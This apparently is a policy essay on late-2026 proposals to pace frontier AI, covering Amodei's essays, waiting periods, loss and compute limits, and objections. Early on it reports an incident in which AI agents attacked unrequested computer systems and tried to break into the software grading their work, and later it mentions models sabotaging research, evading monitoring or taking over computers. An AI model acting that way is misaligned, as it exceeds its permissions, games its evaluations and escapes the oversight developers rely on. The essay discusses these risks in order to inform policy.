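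John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Two companies in an assurance game can lack this common knowledge even when both would like to pace development. But signing requires little, and most of the signatories don't decide how much their employers spend on research.

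The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that in September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had improved drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the research. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet.

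He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers have plenty to study in current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access much like that of its own employees, as some banks do for government supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

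The heads of its main competitors replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 that "we need to pace the frontier". At seven in the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In the remarks Berkowitz quotes, none of the three named a speed, a date or a limit.

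### What each company has promised

At the end of November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with proposals for a law and a list of steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) summarizes both. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, set a waiting period before a new model could help to improve later ones, and stop companies from passing certain levels of capability until their safety measures had caught up.

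| Company | What it did or promised on its own | What it asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Access for embedded evaluators | Matching access at other companies, common limits, talks with China |
| Anthropic, November | A 14-day wait before new models do capabilities research; the next pretraining run postponed from November to January or later; a pause in general releases of new frontier models | A law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first |
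| OpenAI | Publication of its pretraining loss | Common limits based partly on that loss |
| Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI | Public support from Hassabis and Musk | Nothing specific |

Anthropic also said it had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. It paused releases until it had better software for detecting misuse. Amodei described these steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

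Anthropic recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopts only 14 days on its own. This gap suggests how much competition limits the company, which would presumably follow its own advice if it were free to choose its own pace.

### What a waiting period would do

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Even 14 days of waiting costs much less than 14 days of progress, because the company goes on working with its previous model. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $w$ days delays progress by

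$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If $s$ is 1.5, a 14-day wait means losing less than five days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days means losing 20 to 30.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the 14 days are hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that Anthropic will lose control after six more generations of models and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, humanity gains only 84 days, or 28 if the formula is applied to the same six generations.

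A wait can still be useful if evaluators use it to examine the new model before that model helps build its successor. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed a much longer wait. Under this proposal, companies could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its aims.

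### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki made OpenAI's main proposal when he published the company's loss record in November. Under it, developers would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. They could then move to the next limit.

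A limit on training compute would be simpler, but developers could get around it by finding better algorithms. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers loss to compute because loss reflects improvements in both compute and algorithms. A company can also measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before it has spent months turning the model into a product. As Kaplan notes, researchers can use loss at that stage to forecast how strong the model will be.

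*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Companies' losses are hard to compare, and a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger. The measure leaves out progress after pretraining. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, so the remaining room for improvement is also unknown. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could make losses comparable fairly easily with a shared set of test texts. They are much more worried about developers who comply only nominally with the limit.

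Their example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter zero probability. An auditor would notice this at once, but a subtler trick could hide much of a model's ability. Suppose a developer makes its model reserve a tenth of its probability for a meaningless token. The probability of every real token falls by a tenth, and the loss rises by $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score about 0.87, more than two-thirds of the way back to GPT-4's 0.91. The model would remain just as capable in use, since the developer could discard the meaningless token whenever anyone ran it. Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and try to recover any hidden ability.

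Kaplan replied on 4 December with three drawbacks, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026). The first also concerns progress after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137 against o3's 149, so a falling limit would have stopped the weaker model first. The second is that developers could easily make their loss look worse.

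The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that badly designed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica also reports from the same reply that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

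Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks these could work with Amodei's waiting period. The added measures cover what loss leaves out, but they make a limit harder to agree on. Loss is a single number measured on a fixed text, while people can disagree about how much a model has sped up research, as METR and Anthropic's staff did.

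Kaplan has an interest in the choice, since Anthropic's pretraining had not stalled as OpenAI's had, and a given limit would affect the two companies differently. But independent critics raise the same objections. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a loss limit, because companies that had accepted one could later amend it and add other limits.

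### Limits on research computing

A limit on loss would also let companies keep finding better algorithms without using them. Larsen and colleagues call such a stock of unused improvements an overhang. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a company that respects a limit for a year and then abandons it can immediately train with six times the effective compute. The steep fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026 may be an example, if it came from two years of accumulated improvements. Someone could also steal the unused methods.

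Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to limit the research itself by limiting the computing it can use. Their plan begins with disclosure. A company logs every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip type and the hours used. It converts the hours into a common unit, so that an hour on a fast chip counts for more. It then sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor checks. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer.

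In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. After a reallocation, it uses 19 per cent for research and 51 per cent for customers. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway progress by a year. They think a year is probably too short to make AI safe, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

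A cap on research's share of computing also weakens as the company's total computing grows. Lowering the share from 64 to 15 per cent cuts research computing by a factor of 4.3. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, research computing will return to its old level after about 19 months. A regulator that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the limit in chip-hours.

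Companies would be tempted to relabel capabilities research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities research. They point out that the safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that this would leave the company no computing for safety work. Lifland and colleagues would require a company to devote perhaps 70 per cent of its computing to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. This would avoid much of the relabelling problem, because a company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would be giving its discoveries to its rivals.

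Anthropic had already proposed in September that companies publish how they allocate their computing. This was one of three measures it listed, along with the share of research that AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. Embedded evaluators could check such figures, so Amodei's first step would support almost any of these limits.

### A shared measure as a maximum

The international chip roadmap also gave competitors a shared measure, but chip makers treated its targets as a minimum and tried to beat them. Pachocki's limits would be a maximum, which is harder to enforce. A chip maker that fell behind lost customers, so the roadmap committee never had to punish anyone. A developer that crossed a loss limit would gain an advantage and could hide the model while using it for research. Every serious version of the proposals therefore includes auditors, which the roadmap did not have.

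The roadmap also tied each target to a year, whereas Pachocki ties each limit to a milestone in monitoring. If safety research went slowly, the limits would stay in place longer. But as Larsen and colleagues point out, Pachocki doesn't say who would decide when developers had reached a milestone. The chip industry's working groups repeatedly changed their targets for memory cells as the dates approached. AI companies waiting at a limit, with expensive chips available for the next model, would have a much stronger motive to declare a milestone met.

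If companies trusted a limit, each would know roughly what its rivals were aiming for, as with the roadmap, and could be reassured that they weren't about to pull ahead. Audited disclosure would help even without a cap, because each company could see whether its rivals had actually moved computing away from research.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to pacing concerns China. Berkowitz reports that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart in September. Amodei partly accepts the objection. He wrote in his first essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and he would protect it by tightening export controls on chips.

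Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, and would have worse models and algorithms to steal. If so, the lead would shrink by less than the length of the American slowdown. This is convincing for developers who follow closely behind, but less so if a Chinese company is close to the frontier and can advance on its own. Amodei also welcomes a hotline that the American government has agreed with China for reporting AI incidents. It could build some trust, but it doesn't limit research.

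David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, suspected a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that protect them from competitors. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and Anthropic's steps in November partly meet that challenge. A common maximum would also protect the leaders poorly, since it would hold them back while others caught up. Rules on testing and evaluators fit his suspicion better, because a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the same costs with less revenue. Amodei does ask for rules that would bind his own company further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

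Others object that the companies should just stop. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can make it safe. He wants Anthropic to lead by example and draw others into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz replies that a company has to stay near the front to lead, which encourages its rivals to go faster. Such a company probably does both, drawing rivals toward safety and speeding them up, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

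The last obstacle is money. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and would do it better as a private company. Anthropic went public in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delays. Investors evidently didn't expect the delays to cost much, but they might react differently to a 90-day wait or a cap on research. They could accept Larsen and Dean's cap more easily than a halt, because it would leave more computing for paying customers.

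### Model releases and the first delays

Capabilities kept rising through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 on its capability index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within about a week. The best score had been about 159 in March, and it rose as much in the next eight months as in the whole previous year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for any limit based on measured ability.

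These releases are weak evidence against the promises, because the companies had probably done much of the work on the new models before September and none of the September endorsements ruled out a release. Still, two companies whose leaders had publicly agreed on a slower pace released competing models within days of each other. Anthropic paused its general releases only around the time it had a record-breaking model on the market, when a pause would do it the least harm.

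The postponed pretraining run is better evidence that a company can choose to slow down. Amodei said that no incident had forced the delay, and that six weeks is a long time when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, which Anthropic might have wanted to do anyway. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the company would have accepted without that benefit.

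The companies' expectations of one another have changed more than their conduct. Before July a company might have assumed that its rivals would reject any slowdown. Now their leaders have publicly endorsed one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss figures that they used to keep secret. If the companies are in an assurance game, this should make pacing easier. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will keep racing despite agreeing in principle to slow down, until someone can enforce a limit. Events so far fit both games, because no company has yet had to decide whether to match a large, verified slowdown by a rival.

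Government could change the incentives, but its position has been unsettled. In September, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended industry-wide steps such as embedded evaluators, and Altman says the companies agreed under it to establish safety standards. In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic were still discussing which measure a common limit should use. Anthropic plans to begin its next pretraining run in January, and Amodei says it will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then.
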